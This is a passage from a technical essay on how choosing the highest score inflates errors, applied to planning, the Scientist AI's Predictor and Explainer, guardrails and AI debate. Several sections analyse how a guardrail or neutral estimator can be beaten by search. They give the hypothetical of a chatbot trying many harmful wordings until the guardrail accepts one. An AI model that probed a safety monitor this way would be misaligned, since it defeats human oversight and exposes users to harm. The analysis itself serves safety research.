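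Other recent experiments give conflicting results on longer plans. In *InJePA* (2026), a visual navigation program reached its goal 64 percent of the time when planning four steps ahead and 58 percent when planning eight. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that planning too few steps ahead could be worse. It compared an expert's actions with 100 random sequences for a goal 20 steps away. When the model predicted only 5 steps ahead, about a third of the random sequences ranked above the expert's on average, but when it predicted 20, the expert's always ranked first. Random sequences are an easy test, though, because no search has selected them to exploit the model's errors.

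*CriticJEPA* (2026) used such a search, repeatedly adjusting a plan to lower its predicted distance from the goal. The actual error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 after 10 adjustments, but was 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, and the amount by which predictions were too optimistic rose from 8.6 to 16.7. The plan's length never changed, so the optimizer's curse came from comparing more plans rather than from looking further ahead.

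Deeper search can also do worse because it uses too much computing time. In *Think Neither Too Fast Nor Too Slow*, Moerland, Deichler and colleagues gave a program a perfect model and a fixed total time for planning and learning. Intermediate amounts of planning worked best on all three tasks, since a program that planned longer before each action completed fewer episodes to learn from. In *Depth or Description?* (2026), a three-step search did worse than a two-step search when both had a limit of 4,096 simulated transitions per decision. The three-step search often reached the limit before it had finished evaluating a single candidate, and then fell back on the one-step answer. Completing the two-step search first and keeping its answer as the fallback fixed the problem without any improvement to the scores.

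If scoring errors are the cause, a planner can discount the least reliable scores. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) trains several value functions and lowers a plan's final score when their estimates disagree. Like shrinkage, this penalizes noisy scores more than reliable ones, but it can't correct an error that all the value functions share.

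## When an inference network picks hypotheses by its own score

A robot that heads for an overrated state soon gets a lower reward than it predicted, which can be used to correct its value function. An overrated explanation can go uncorrected for much longer, because nobody observes its exact posterior probability. It therefore matters whether a system only scores explanations with an inference network or also picks the one with the highest score.

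### How the Scientist AI answers a question

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing the Scientist AI to make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. In the 2025 design, a world model generated each causal theory with a frequency proportional to its prior times its likelihood, and an inference network answered questions by averaging over the theories' predictions. The network could train on synthetic examples from the world model, so its accuracy depended more on computing power than on the amount of real data.

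In 2026, Bengio and colleagues revised the design to center on the Predictor, a network that takes a context $x$ and a statement $y$ and returns $Q(y \mid x)$, an approximation of the exact posterior $P_n(y \mid x)$ after $n$ observations. The training data separate facts from claims. If a website asserts that the Earth is flat, the data record only that the website asserted it, and the Predictor has to infer whether the claim is true. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world.

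For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that bear on the answer, such as "the bearing is worn". The Explainer doesn't decide whether they are true. The Predictor draws truth values for them at random, using its own probabilities, and estimates $y$ given each draw. With $K$ draws $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the answer is the average:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(y \mid x, z_k), \qquad z_k \sim Q(z \mid x).$$

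Suppose someone asks whether the vibrating pump will fail within a month, and the chance is 0.05 with a blocked filter, 0.3 with a worn bearing and 0.9 with a cracked impeller. Weighting these by the exact posteriors of 0.23, 0.46 and 0.31 gives 0.43. A program that picked the worn bearing and ignored the other two would answer 0.3. If the network overrated the worn bearing at 0.7 and scaled the other two down proportionally, the weighted average would be 0.37, which is still too low but closer to 0.43 because it includes the cracked impeller.

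This design averages over hypotheses rather than maximizing. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two theories that fit all past observations equally well. The system averages over both instead of choosing one or seeking an experiment to decide between them.

If the Predictor were exact, the answer wouldn't depend on which statements the Explainer proposed. By the law of total probability, averaging $P_n(y \mid x, z)$ over the truth values of any statements $z$ gives $P_n(y \mid x)$, so a bad Explainer would waste computing time without biasing the result.

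### Where a maximum could enter

The simplest case is a user who wants one best explanation. A mechanic, for example, needs a specific diagnosis rather than an average over possible ones. The Scientist AI can return the statements behind a prediction for people to inspect. If the interface shows the highest-scoring explanation along with its score, the optimizer's curse applies to that score.

Training the Explainer could also introduce a maximum over $Q$'s scores. Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to propose relevant statements, a requirement that many training objectives could meet. If the objective rewards statements that $Q$ rates as probable, the Explainer will learn to find statements that $Q$ overrates. The 2025 design included a suggestion to favor short explanations that reduce the network's uncertainty about the answer. With exact probabilities, this would select informative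 explanations, but with approximate ones it also selects explanations that make the network mistakenly confident.

A search could also form inside the Predictor. A large network trained on hard questions might learn to compare several explanations internally and base its answer on the best one. Researchers call such a learned search an inner optimizer. The formula above would still describe an average, but each term in it could depend on a maximum taken inside the network.

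Bengio's safety proposals also include a deliberate maximum. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One unknown member is right. A majority vote on whether an action is dangerous could overrule that member, but the highest estimate of harm on the committee is always at least as high as the correct one. Since real theories differ in plausibility, the proposed search looks for one that is both plausible and alarming:

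$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_\tau \; P(\tau \mid D)\, f(\tau).$$

Let $P(\tau \mid D)$ be the posterior of theory $\tau$ given the data $D$, $f(\tau)$ the probability of harm according to that theory, and $\tau^*$ the true theory. The cautious theory $\tilde\tau$ maximizes the product $P(\tau \mid D) f(\tau)$, so $P(\tau^* \mid D) f(\tau^*) \le P(\tilde\tau \mid D) f(\tilde\tau)$. With enough independent data from the same source, the true theory ends up with the highest posterior, provided its prior wasn't zero. Then $f(\tau^*) \le f(\tilde\tau)$, so the cautious theory's estimate is an upper limit on the true risk.

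That argument uses exact posteriors. With approximate ones, the effect of the curse depends on how the guardrail, the component that blocks dangerous actions, uses the result. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposes rejecting an action if the product of posterior and harm exceeds a threshold for any theory. Under this rule, an upward error can only cause a false alarm. Suppose 1,000 theories are equally plausible and each predicts a 1 percent chance of harm. Every product is then 0.00001. Suppose also that the threshold is ten times higher. If the logarithms of the estimated products have normal errors with standard deviation 1, about 11 theories will cross the threshold by error alone, so the guardrail will almost always reject an action that an exact calculation would accept.

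The bound $f(\tilde\tau)$ is less robust, because overestimating a mild theory's posterior can push the bound below the true risk. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.4 and predicts harm with probability 0.4, while a milder rival has 0.3 for both. The true theory has the larger product of posterior and harm probability, 0.16 against 0.09. If the network overestimates the rival's posterior as 0.55, the rival's product rises to 0.165 and exceeds the true theory's. The reported bound is then 0.3, below the true risk of 0.4.

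The selection also reverses if an AI agent keeps proposing actions until the guardrail accepts one. The guardrail has then likely underestimated the harm of the accepted action.

### How much the winner's odds are overstated

For a hypothesis $h$ and data $d$, the score is $\log Q(h \mid d)$, the true value is $\log P(h \mid d)$, and the error is the difference:

$$\varepsilon_h = \log \frac{Q(h \mid d)}{P(h \mid d)}.$$

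Suppose a program scores 1,000 hypotheses by estimating the natural logarithm of each one's posterior. The exact log posteriors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and the errors in the estimates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The reliability, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the exact log posteriors, is $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. On average, the winning score is $\sqrt5 \times 3.24 = 7.25$ above the mean, and the remaining fifth of the variance means that one fifth of this gap, or 1.45, is error. The program therefore overstates the winner's odds against a typical hypothesis by a factor of about $e^{1.45} \approx 4.3$.

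The winner is still a good choice. Its true value is 5.80 above the average, compared with 6.48 for the best hypothesis on the list, so it is typically about half as probable as the best one and far more probable than most.

If the program rescales the 1,000 estimates to add up to one, the winner's odds against any rival stay the same, but its probability becomes less inflated. The program would typically report about 12 percent for a hypothesis whose exact posterior is 4.5 percent. This partial correction is unreliable when the list is incomplete, as is normal for scientific hypotheses.

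A weaker form of the curse remains even when nothing takes a maximum. If a program draws hypotheses at random in proportion to $Q$, the average error of the ones it draws is

$$\sum_h Q(h \mid d) \log \frac{Q(h \mid d)}{P(h \mid d)}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is never negative when both add up to one. In the example, it corresponds to overstating the drawn hypothesis's probability by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 2.6 for the top-scoring one. This overstatement biases the averaged answer to a question such as whether the pump will fail only if the overrated hypotheses tend to agree about the pump.

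### A neutral estimator can still be misled

Fornasiere and colleagues call the two components an estimator and a generator. They argue that only the estimator has to be neutral, meaning that it has no preference about what happens in the world. In their view, it doesn't matter if the generator sometimes produces "misleading or self-serving arguments" as long as the estimator evaluates them neutrally.

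An estimator that is neutral in this sense can still make mistakes, and a generator can select for those mistakes even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a claim has an exact posterior of 0.1, and a generator writes 1,000 arguments for it that contain no evidence, so the posterior should stay at 0.1 after each one. Suppose also that the estimator's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale and no bias toward the claim. Its estimates will average about 0.13 over the 1,000 arguments, but the argument that yields the highest estimate will typically put the claim at about 0.74.

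Their claim is therefore right if the estimator is exact, and nearly right here if the system averages over everything the generator proposes. It fails if the system keeps only the highest-scoring argument. Averaging doesn't remove the problem completely, because a generator could learn which *sets* of statements lead to higher averages and steer the answer by choosing among them.

Fornasiere and colleagues compare their design to proof systems in computer science, where a weak but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. The comparison leaves out the fact that when a trained network serves as the verifier, its errors are already in place before the generator starts, so the generator can keep trying arguments until one happens to exploit them. In the probabilistically checkable proofs they cite, the verifier chooses at random which parts to check after the prover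 has finished, so it is likely to reject a false claim whatever proof the prover writes.

### What the 2026 accuracy guarantee covers

Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that people can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence. The 2026 paper makes this precise with a property called epistemic caution. For a tolerance $\rho$ between 0 and 1, Definition 4.2 counts a query as a failure if

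$$Q(y \mid x) > 1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2} \;\text{ while }\; P_n(y \mid x) < 1 - \rho,$$

or if $Q(y \mid x) < \rho/2$ while $P_n(y \mid x) > \rho$. With $\rho = 0.1$, for example, the Predictor fails if it gives more than 0.95 to a statement whose exact posterior is below 0.90. It is epistemically cautious if the share of failures among run-time queries goes to zero as training continues.

Proposition 4.14 shows that the Predictor has this property, but nearly all the work is done by Assumption 4.13. Let $\lambda_n$ be the distribution of queries at run time and $Q_t$ the Predictor after $t$ training steps. The assumption is that, for some tolerance $\delta_t$ that shrinks to zero,

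$$\lambda_n\big(\{(x,y) : |Q_t(y \mid x) - P_n(y \mid x)| > \delta_t\}\big) \to 0 .$$

In any failure, $Q_t$ and $P_n$ differ by more than $\rho/2$, so failures must become rare once $\delta_t$ is below $\rho/2$. The proof is correct, but it only shows for confident predictions what was already assumed for all predictions.

In Remark 4.15, Bengio and colleagues note that this guarantee applies to the distribution of queries as a whole. After any finite amount of training, the Predictor can still be overconfident on some rare queries. They compare these queries to experiments in untested conditions that overturn a well-established theory.

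A search is good at finding rare queries. Suppose the Predictor badly overrates one candidate hypothesis in 10,000, and candidates are independent:

| Candidates compared | Chance that at least one is badly overrated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% |

If a badly overrated candidate always wins, a search over 10,000 candidates returns a bad answer 63 percent of the time, even though 99.99 percent of the Predictor's individual scores are fine. An average over all queries would barely show the problem.

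The guarantee can still be useful if failures are rare enough. Whether or not the errors are independent, the chance that a list of $N$ candidates includes a failure is at most $N$ times the failure rate. With a rate of one in a million, a search over 10,000 candidates would include a failure at most 1 percent of the time. This limit assumes that the candidates come from the distribution used to establish the rate, so it doesn't apply to a search that builds its candidates step by step to raise the score.

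If $\lambda_n$ were defined to include every query that the search produces, or only the winning ones, the assumption would cover those queries, but only by assuming what is in doubt. The assumption also keeps $\lambda_n$ fixed while training changes $Q_t$. A search that follows the Predictor's scores produces different queries after each round of training, so the distribution of queries shifts toward the Predictor's remaining errors.

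The definition also measures differences between probabilities rather than ratios. If a hypothesis has an exact posterior of 0.000001 and the Predictor gives it a score of 0.001, the error is less than 0.001, but the score is a thousand times too high. On a list of very specific theories, where every posterior is tiny, a score that inflated could easily be enough to win. The definition also wouldn't count the earlier winner, with a score of 12 percent and a posterior of 4.5 percent, as a failure at $\rho = 0.1$, because 12 percent isn't a confident prediction.

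An example in the same paper shows how much a search could change the odds of severe harm. Bengio and colleagues consider a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot and suppose that severe harm requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If each misjudgment has probability 0.01 and all are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$. This calculation is an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

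If the chatbot can try 1,000 harmful wordings for every turn and use any that the guardrail accepts, then with the same error rate and the same independence, it finds an acceptable wording on a given turn with probability 0.99996, and on all 10,000 turns with probability 0.65. The Predictor's errors are no more coordinated than before, but the search outside it finds them and uses one on each turn. Real wordings of one message would share many errors, and an operator could limit the number of attempts. Bengio and colleagues also place adversarial queries outside the scope of their argument. Even so, the earlier, tiny probability holds only if nobody searches for harmful wordings that the guardrail accepts.

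### Averaging, consistency checks, compute and abstention

Bengio and colleagues have several replies to worries about approximate posteriors, and each of them helps to some extent against the optimizer's curse.

Averaging is the most direct remedy because it doesn't take a maximum. In the example with 1,000 empty arguments, it kept the estimate near 0.13 instead of 0.74. But it doesn't cancel shared errors. If the network underestimates how often loose mounting bolts make pumps vibrate, that error will affect every explanation in the average. Averaging also doesn't help a mechanic who needs to know which part to replace.

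Consistency checks use the rules of probability to expose errors. Suppose the network gives "worn bearing" a score of 0.7, but its scores for all the ways the bearing could have worn, listed without overlap, add up to 0.45. At least one of those scores must be wrong. The training objective penalizes such conflicts, and Bengio and colleagues argue that a chain of reasoning that looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion will contain one somewhere. This should catch many isolated overestimates, which are the errors that choosing the highest score favors. But probabilities can be consistent and still wrong, as with the pump program that ignores the data and always returns its priors. And if a search uses consistency as part of the score, it will favor errors that pass the check.

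More computing power reduces the errors themselves. The Predictor's target is the posterior given the data it already has, so further training can in principle bring it closer without new observations. In the 1,000-hypothesis example, halving the errors' standard deviation lowers the overstatement of the winner's odds from a factor of 4.3 to 1.5. Using the better network to search 10 billion hypotheses would raise the factor only to 2.2. Better accuracy therefore outweighs a wider search when errors are normal, but it might not when they are heavy-tailed, because training could lower the typical error while leaving a few very large ones for the search to find.

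The Scientist AI's guardrail can abstain by returning "no prediction", and Bengio and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for approximation error before acting on a probability. That margin should grow with the number of hypotheses searched. If errors are normally distributed, a margin of 1.64 standard deviations leaves a 5 percent chance that a single hypothesis is overestimated by more than the margin. Keeping that chance at 5 percent for whichever of 1,000 hypotheses wins takes a margin of about 3.89 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the program would have to divide the winner's odds by 49 instead of 5, and it would often abstain.

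### Asking the same network again

The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so asking it about the winner again, without random draws, returns the same inflated score.

Rephrasing the question or drawing new statements from the Explainer can produce a different score, but the two scores share the network's weights and therefore many of its errors. The share of the winner's error that survives is again the correlation between the two sets of errors. In the 1,000-hypothesis example, with errors of equal size and correlations chosen for illustration:

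| Second score | Correlation of errors | Overstatement of the winner's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, same question | 1 | 4.3 times |
| Same network, question rephrased | 0.8 | 3.2 times |
| Another network, same training data | 0.5 | 2.1 times |
| Estimate with independent errors | 0 | none on average |

Averaging the winner's score over a hundred rephrasings would make it less variable, but if all of them had a correlation of 0.8 with the original score, the average would still be 3.2 times too high. Its stability could make it look more trustworthy than it is.

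With an ensemble, or group of separately trained networks, one network can choose the hypothesis and another can rescore it, as in double Q-learning. Alternatively, the program can average the networks' scores before choosing, which improves the choice itself. Disagreement among the networks also identifies hypotheses that at least one of them has scored wrongly. None of these methods removes errors that all the networks share.

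If the likelihoods are easy to compute, the program can compare the winner with a rival by Bayes' rule, without using the network. For the pump, the prior times the likelihood is 0.12 for the worn bearing and 0.08 for the cracked impeller, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 regardless of the network's estimates. When the likelihoods are too hard to compute, the 2025 design allowed the inference network to estimate them, which would bring the network's errors back into the check.

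### Does training remove a harmful search?

The 2026 design requires a training loss that is zero only when $Q$ equals the exact posterior on every query. A Predictor with zero loss would have no errors for a search to select. Before the loss reaches zero, it still discourages harmful internal searches. If a network compares explanations internally and reports the winner's inflated score, its answers will be overconfident, which the loss penalizes.

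How well the correction carries over to new conditions depends on what the network learns. Suppose it trains while comparing 10 explanations at a time, with the same spreads as before. The winner's log score is then too high by 0.69 on average. The network could learn to move every score a fifth of the way back to the average, which would remain right for any number of explanations as long as the errors stayed normal. Or it could learn to subtract 0.69 from the winner's log score, which would work equally well on average during training but would leave the winner's odds overstated by a factor of about 2.1 with 1,000 explanations at run time. Both corrections remove the average overestimate during training, so measuring that average can't distinguish them. A loss applied to each score can, but only weakly for extreme scores that training seldom produces.

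The weight training gives different queries also matters. Bengio and colleagues require a minimum share of that weight for safety queries. If the share is 1 percent and no query can have a negative loss, an overall average loss of 0.001 still allows an average loss of up to 0.1 on the safety queries. Queries about hypotheses that win wide searches could have a far smaller share unless designers deliberately include them.

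The paper's argument about inner optimizers addresses a different danger, a Predictor that steers the world toward a particular harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would require many coordinated errors, that such Predictors should be extremely rare among those with a similar loss, and that training does not directly favor them. Even if this is right, an internal search can exaggerate ordinary errors without aiming at anything. The paper explicitly leaves harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes out of its safety argument.

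Training on selected hypotheses would address those mistakes more directly. Bengio suggests drawing hypotheses from the network itself and checking them against data, so that training can rule out the ones that don't fit. Because the network draws overrated hypotheses too often, this concentrates the checking on the ones that would most mislead a search. Engineers could go further by running the same wide search they plan to use later, checking the top-scoring hypotheses, and training on the results.

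This works much less well for hypotheses the network underrates. If the network gives a hypothesis 0.0001 when its exact posterior is 0.2, it will turn up about once in 10,000 draws. Bengio considers these missing hypotheses the really serious danger, since the one that predicts harm could be among them, whereas a spurious hypothesis mostly makes a guardrail too cautious. He proposes drawing some candidates from a more exploratory generator and including theories people have already written down.

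Training on winners also changes which hypotheses win, because lowering one inflated score lets another candidate take its place. The update may also create new errors. The checks used to train the network can no longer measure its remaining bias fairly, because the network has adapted to them. Engineers would need to run new searches on problems small enough for exact calculation, using search widths greater than those in training, and compare each winner's score with its exact posterior.

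## Longer chains and deeper trees of hypotheses

A search over hypotheses can go deeper in two ways. It can add steps to an argument, or it can refine a hypothesis, for example from "the bearing is worn" to "the bearing is worn because the grease line clogged". Nau's theorem covers neither, because it concerns two players with opposite aims, and a program looking for an explanation usually has no opponent. Whether depth makes such a program's results worse depends mainly on how it combines scores and whether the extra steps bring in evidence.

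### Multiplying along a chain

Bengio and colleagues allow the Explainer, which proposes statements, to arrange them in a chain. The probability of the whole chain is then a product:

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_k \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(z_i \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{i-1}).$$

This is an identity, so the product is exact if every factor is. If the Predictor estimates the factors, its errors add up on the logarithmic scale. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$ per step and a correlation of $r$ between any two steps, the total has a standard deviation of

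$$\sigma\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\,r},$$

which is $\sigma\sqrt{k}$ for independent errors and $\sigma k$ for fully shared ones. Take $\sigma = 0.2$, so that a single step is typically off by a factor of 1.2. After 25 steps, the chain is typically off by a factor of 2.7 if the errors are independent, 6.3 if their correlation is only 0.1, and about 150 if they are the same at every step.

A small bias in one direction also builds up over a chain. Suppose each of 20 steps has an exact probability of 0.90 and the Predictor gives it 0.95. No single step counts as a failure under the paper's definition of epistemic caution with a tolerance of 0.1, but the estimate for the whole chain is 0.36 instead of 0.12. Consistency checks alone wouldn't remove these overestimates, because they can be consistent with one another.

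Some programs multiply probabilities without conditioning each on the previous ones. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) scores a mathematical goal by multiplying the estimated chances of proving its subgoals, which it assumes to be independent "for simplicity". As with the product rule in games, the result is inaccurate if the subgoals tend to succeed or fail together. If ten subgoals each have a 0.9 chance and always succeed or fail together, the chance of proving them all is 0.9, but the product is 0.35. Splitting a goal into more subgoals can therefore make it look harder than it is.

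### Choosing the best of many chains

With two possible continuations at every step, there are 33 million chains of 25 steps. When a planner scores only the end of each path, the best score's overestimate grows no faster than the square root of the depth. Here, every step adds a new error, so the overestimate grows in proportion to the depth. A theorem in *Extrema of log-correlated random variables* (2016) covers a binary tree with independent normal errors on every branch. The largest total error after $k$ steps is close to

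$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2}\;k \;-\; \frac{3\sigma}{2\sqrt{2\ln 2}}\,\ln k .$$

Many of these chains share their early steps, but this reduces the overestimate only slightly. Bailey and Keating (2021), in *Maxima of log-correlated fields*, compare such a tree with the same number of unrelated sums and find that the maximum has the same leading term in both cases but is slightly lower for the tree. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and all chains equally good, the highest-scoring of the 33 million would be overestimated by about 5.5 on the log scale if they shared no steps, and by a little over 5 in the tree. Both are overestimates by a factor of more than 150.

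As with wider searches, the inflated score doesn't necessarily mean a worse choice. If the exact log probabilities of the steps also vary independently and normally, with standard deviation $\tau$, then at any depth a share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of the winning chain's lead is real.

Choosing the highest-scoring hypothesis can go wrong even when the scores are exact. Suppose a program splits "worn bearing", with a posterior of 0.46, into four equally probable versions of 0.115 each, and leaves "cracked impeller" whole at 0.31. The impeller now has the highest score, although the bearing is still the more probable fault. Adding up the probabilities of the four versions gives 0.46 again and fixes the problem. A refinement can never be more probable than the hypothesis it refines, so ranking hypotheses by probability favors the vague ones when their levels of detail differ.

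### Averaging over sets of statements

The Scientist AI can average its answer over several sets of statements. If the estimates from $K$ sets have errors with standard deviation $s$ and correlation $r$, the average has an error of

$$s\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{K}} .$$

With $s = 0.1$ and 25 sets, the error is 0.02 if $r = 0$ and 0.057 if $r = 0.3$. In the second case, even an unlimited number of sets would leave an error of 0.055.

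Making each set longer adds a limited amount of error. Suppose that at every step, the probability the Predictor's distribution for the next statement gives to any event is off by at most $\epsilon$. Replacing the exact distributions with the estimated ones, one step at a time, moves the final answer by at most $\epsilon$ each time. Ten statements with $\epsilon = 0.01$ can therefore move it by at most 0.1, in addition to any error in the last estimate. This bound is a theorem and doesn't require the errors to be independent.

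Averages are much less safe if the program weights each explanation by an estimated prior times likelihood. Suppose the errors in the logarithms of these weights are normal with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The weights are then too large by an average factor of $e^{s^2/2}$, a special case of the moment formula in *The inefficiency of re-weighted sampling and the curse of system size* (2011). Most of that average comes from log errors near $s^2$. With $s = 3$, the median weight is correct, but the average is 90 times too large because a few explanations are overrated by a factor of around 8,000. Dividing by the total weight cancels the factor of 90, but those few explanations still determine the answer.

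Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that a weighted average typically needs about $e^{D}$ samples, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target distribution and the distribution that supplied the samples. If the log weights are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, then $D = s^2/2$, so a thousand explanations are enough only while $s$ is below about 3.7. If each step of a chain adds an error with standard deviation 1, the program passes that limit after 14 steps when the errors are independent and after 4 when they are shared. Beyond that limit, the largest weight tends to dominate the average, which then behaves like a maximum.

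Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem covers weights that are correct but unequal. When the inequality comes from scoring errors, more samples help only if the errors are unrelated to the answer. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging convergence by the sample variance, which can be misleadingly small when the sample has missed the rare large weights. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) finds that the required sample size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which corresponds here to the length of a chain. The Scientist AI avoids this particular problem by drawing statements from the Predictor's own probabilities and weighting every draw equally.

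### When a critic picks the strongest objection

The minimax recursion amplifies errors because one player picks the best option and the other picks the worst. A plain search for explanations has no such alternation, but adding a critic introduces it. The critic and the hypothesis's defender then each select the judge's errors that favor their own side. Suppose a judge wrongly upholds 5 percent of baseless objections, independently of one another. A critic who raises one at random defeats a sound hypothesis 5 percent of the time. A critic who tries 20 in private and raises the one the judge finds most convincing defeats it 64 percent of the time. If the defender can likewise try 20 replies to a valid objection, and the judge wrongly accepts 5 percent of bad replies, the objection fails 64 percent of the time.

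AI debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judges a small part of the argument, is built on this structure. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how depth can help a dishonest debater. A quick test can show that a large number isn't prime even when nobody can find its factors. A debater who claims such a number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and assert that each range contains none. Both sides know that one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which to attack, and dividing the ranges further doesn't help.

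In their protocol, the second debater instead assigns a probability to each claim, and the first has to identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If nobody can locate the false claim among $q$ ranges, the second debater can give each a $1/q$ chance of being false, and the first has almost nothing to gain by challenging any of them.

The protocol works for correct arguments that are stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most $\epsilon$ of getting the wrong answer, the conclusion has probability at most $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong. A conclusion that needs all $q$ of its subclaims has $\rho = q$. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most of them do has $\rho = 4$. Applying the definition at each of $d$ levels bounds the conclusion's error probability by $\rho^d\epsilon$. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels,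 error rates of 0.1 percent at the bottom could in the worst case overturn the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument it can fully support has an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, which is 1/4,096 in this example. The guaranteed reward for honesty shrinks exponentially with depth, so the second debater needs more computing power to keep its errors below that margin. Correct arguments lose if they are too fragile, but the protection against false arguments doesn't depend on stability. This is the closest result to a theorem about depth in arguments, but it gives worst-case limits and doesn't imply that typical debates get worse as they get longer.

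### Do hypotheses resemble positions in chess?

Chess programs benefit from similar neighboring positions, finely graded scores and more reliable scores deeper in the tree. The theorems about games don't show whether searches over hypotheses have the same advantages, so that has to be tested empirically.

In *MOOSE-Chem2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) rely on something like the first. Their program starts with a vague chemistry hypothesis and adds details level by level, from the general mechanism down to reagents and temperatures. It keeps a change if a language model prefers the new version. They suggest that the model's score for a general idea is roughly an average, or a "soft maximum", over its detailed versions, which smooths out irregularities and makes the search less likely to get stuck. *MOOSE-Copilot* (2026), which builds on their method, gives the same explanation.

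The language model might average the scores or take their maximum. Averaging would smooth them, but taking the maximum would bring back the optimizer's curse. Neither is correct for probabilities, which should be summed. Adding a detail never makes a hypothesis more probable, so a judge that scores the more detailed version higher must be measuring something else, such as usefulness.

The judge's scores were also coarse. When Yang and colleagues compared hypotheses from a search guided by one copy of the model with those from a search guided by three, the judge rated 82 percent of the pairs as ties overall, even though the three-copy search had recovered 40 percent of the components of the published hypotheses and the one-copy search only 32 percent. Deep searches in Nau's trees lost information through ties like these. The Predictor's probabilities are much finer, but the added resolution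 helps only if the details really differ in plausibility.

The third advantage is that a specific hypothesis makes sharper predictions, so it is easier to score if someone has measured what it predicts.

### Refining the pump diagnosis in two ways

Suppose the program has to choose between a worn bearing and a cracked impeller, and the odds are 1.5 to 1 for the bearing, as before. If it scores each on the log scale with an independent normal error of standard deviation 0.3, it picks the bearing 83 percent of the time.

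In the first case, the vibration recording also shows a peak at 75 pulses per second. "Worn bearing" is too vague to predict a particular frequency, so the program's general score does not use the peak. "The bearing's outer ring is cracked" does predict one, because the balls strike the crack at a rate that depends on the shaft speed and the bearing's dimensions. Suppose that half of all worn bearings have this crack, and that the crack makes the peak 20 times as likely as a cracked impeller does. The odds for the refined hypothesis against the impeller are then $1.5 \times 0.5 \times 20 = 15$ to 1. Even if the errors rise to 0.5, the program now picks the bearing more than 99.9 percent of the time.

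The refinement also shows that the first score was wrong. A cracked ring is one kind of worn bearing, so the exact odds for "worn bearing" must have been at least 15 to 1 all along. The improvement depends on scoring the refined hypothesis against the recording. Multiplying the old score for "worn bearing" by an estimated probability of a cracked ring would have kept the old error.

In the second case, there is no such peak, and the program adds details that nobody recorded, such as the brand of grease or which shift last serviced the pump. At each level it adds one of four equally likely details to each diagnosis. The exact odds between the two detailed stories stay at 1.5 to 1, but every new detail adds an error of 0.5 to each story's score:

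| Details added | Chance of picking the bearing, independent errors | Chance of picking the bearing, errors shared along each story |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 4 | 61% | 56% |
| 9 | 57% | 53% |

This is lookahead pathology, even though the program takes no maximum and faces no opponent, because looking further adds errors but no information. The program can reduce the damage by combining scores differently. If it scores all four versions of each diagnosis after one detail and sums the scores, it picks the bearing about 76 percent of the time. If it also makes the probabilities of the four details add up to one, the sum equals its original score and it picks the bearing 83 percent of the time again, so the extra detail neither hurts nor helps.

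### What experiments on refinement have found

No published experiment seems to vary depth alone in a search over scientific hypotheses. *MOOSE-Copilot* describes *MOOSE-Chem2* as the only existing work on refining hypotheses to this level of detail. Yang and colleagues tested their method on 51 chemistry papers from 2024, using a language model trained on earlier data:

| Search | Components of the published hypothesis recovered |
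|---|---|
| One sequence of improvements | 16.6% |
| Several sequences, combined | 31.5% |
| The same, level by level | 40.4% |

The measure counts correct components without penalizing wrong ones, so it favors longer hypotheses, such as the more detailed ones that the level-by-level search produced. Still, two chemistry PhD students preferred the level-by-level results to those of the combined search for 75 percent of the papers, and the reverse for 8 percent. This is good evidence that organizing a search by level of detail helps, but it doesn't show what adding another level would do.

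Other systems test their refinements as they go. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes Arbor, which first runs experiments on a broad idea and then looks for the point where it stops working. To improve a web-search program, for example, Arbor began with the idea that the program's nearly correct answers fit the obvious clues in a question but not the finer ones. Two ways of checking answers more carefully raised accuracy, so later experiments explored the limits of that idea. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) searches a tree of hypotheses and rewards those whose test results most change a language model's beliefs. Its scores therefore depend on evidence, but a hypothesis would also earn a high reward if a faulty test overturned a correct belief.

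*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) showed how much the choice of data matters. The program revised its theories about a text game where players grow plants and animals, and scored each theory by how well it helped a language model predict new observations. Theories developed with observations from random play were worst at predicting how things grow, because random play rarely grows anything. Moving gradually from simple to difficult observations worked about as well as using observations that matched the final test.

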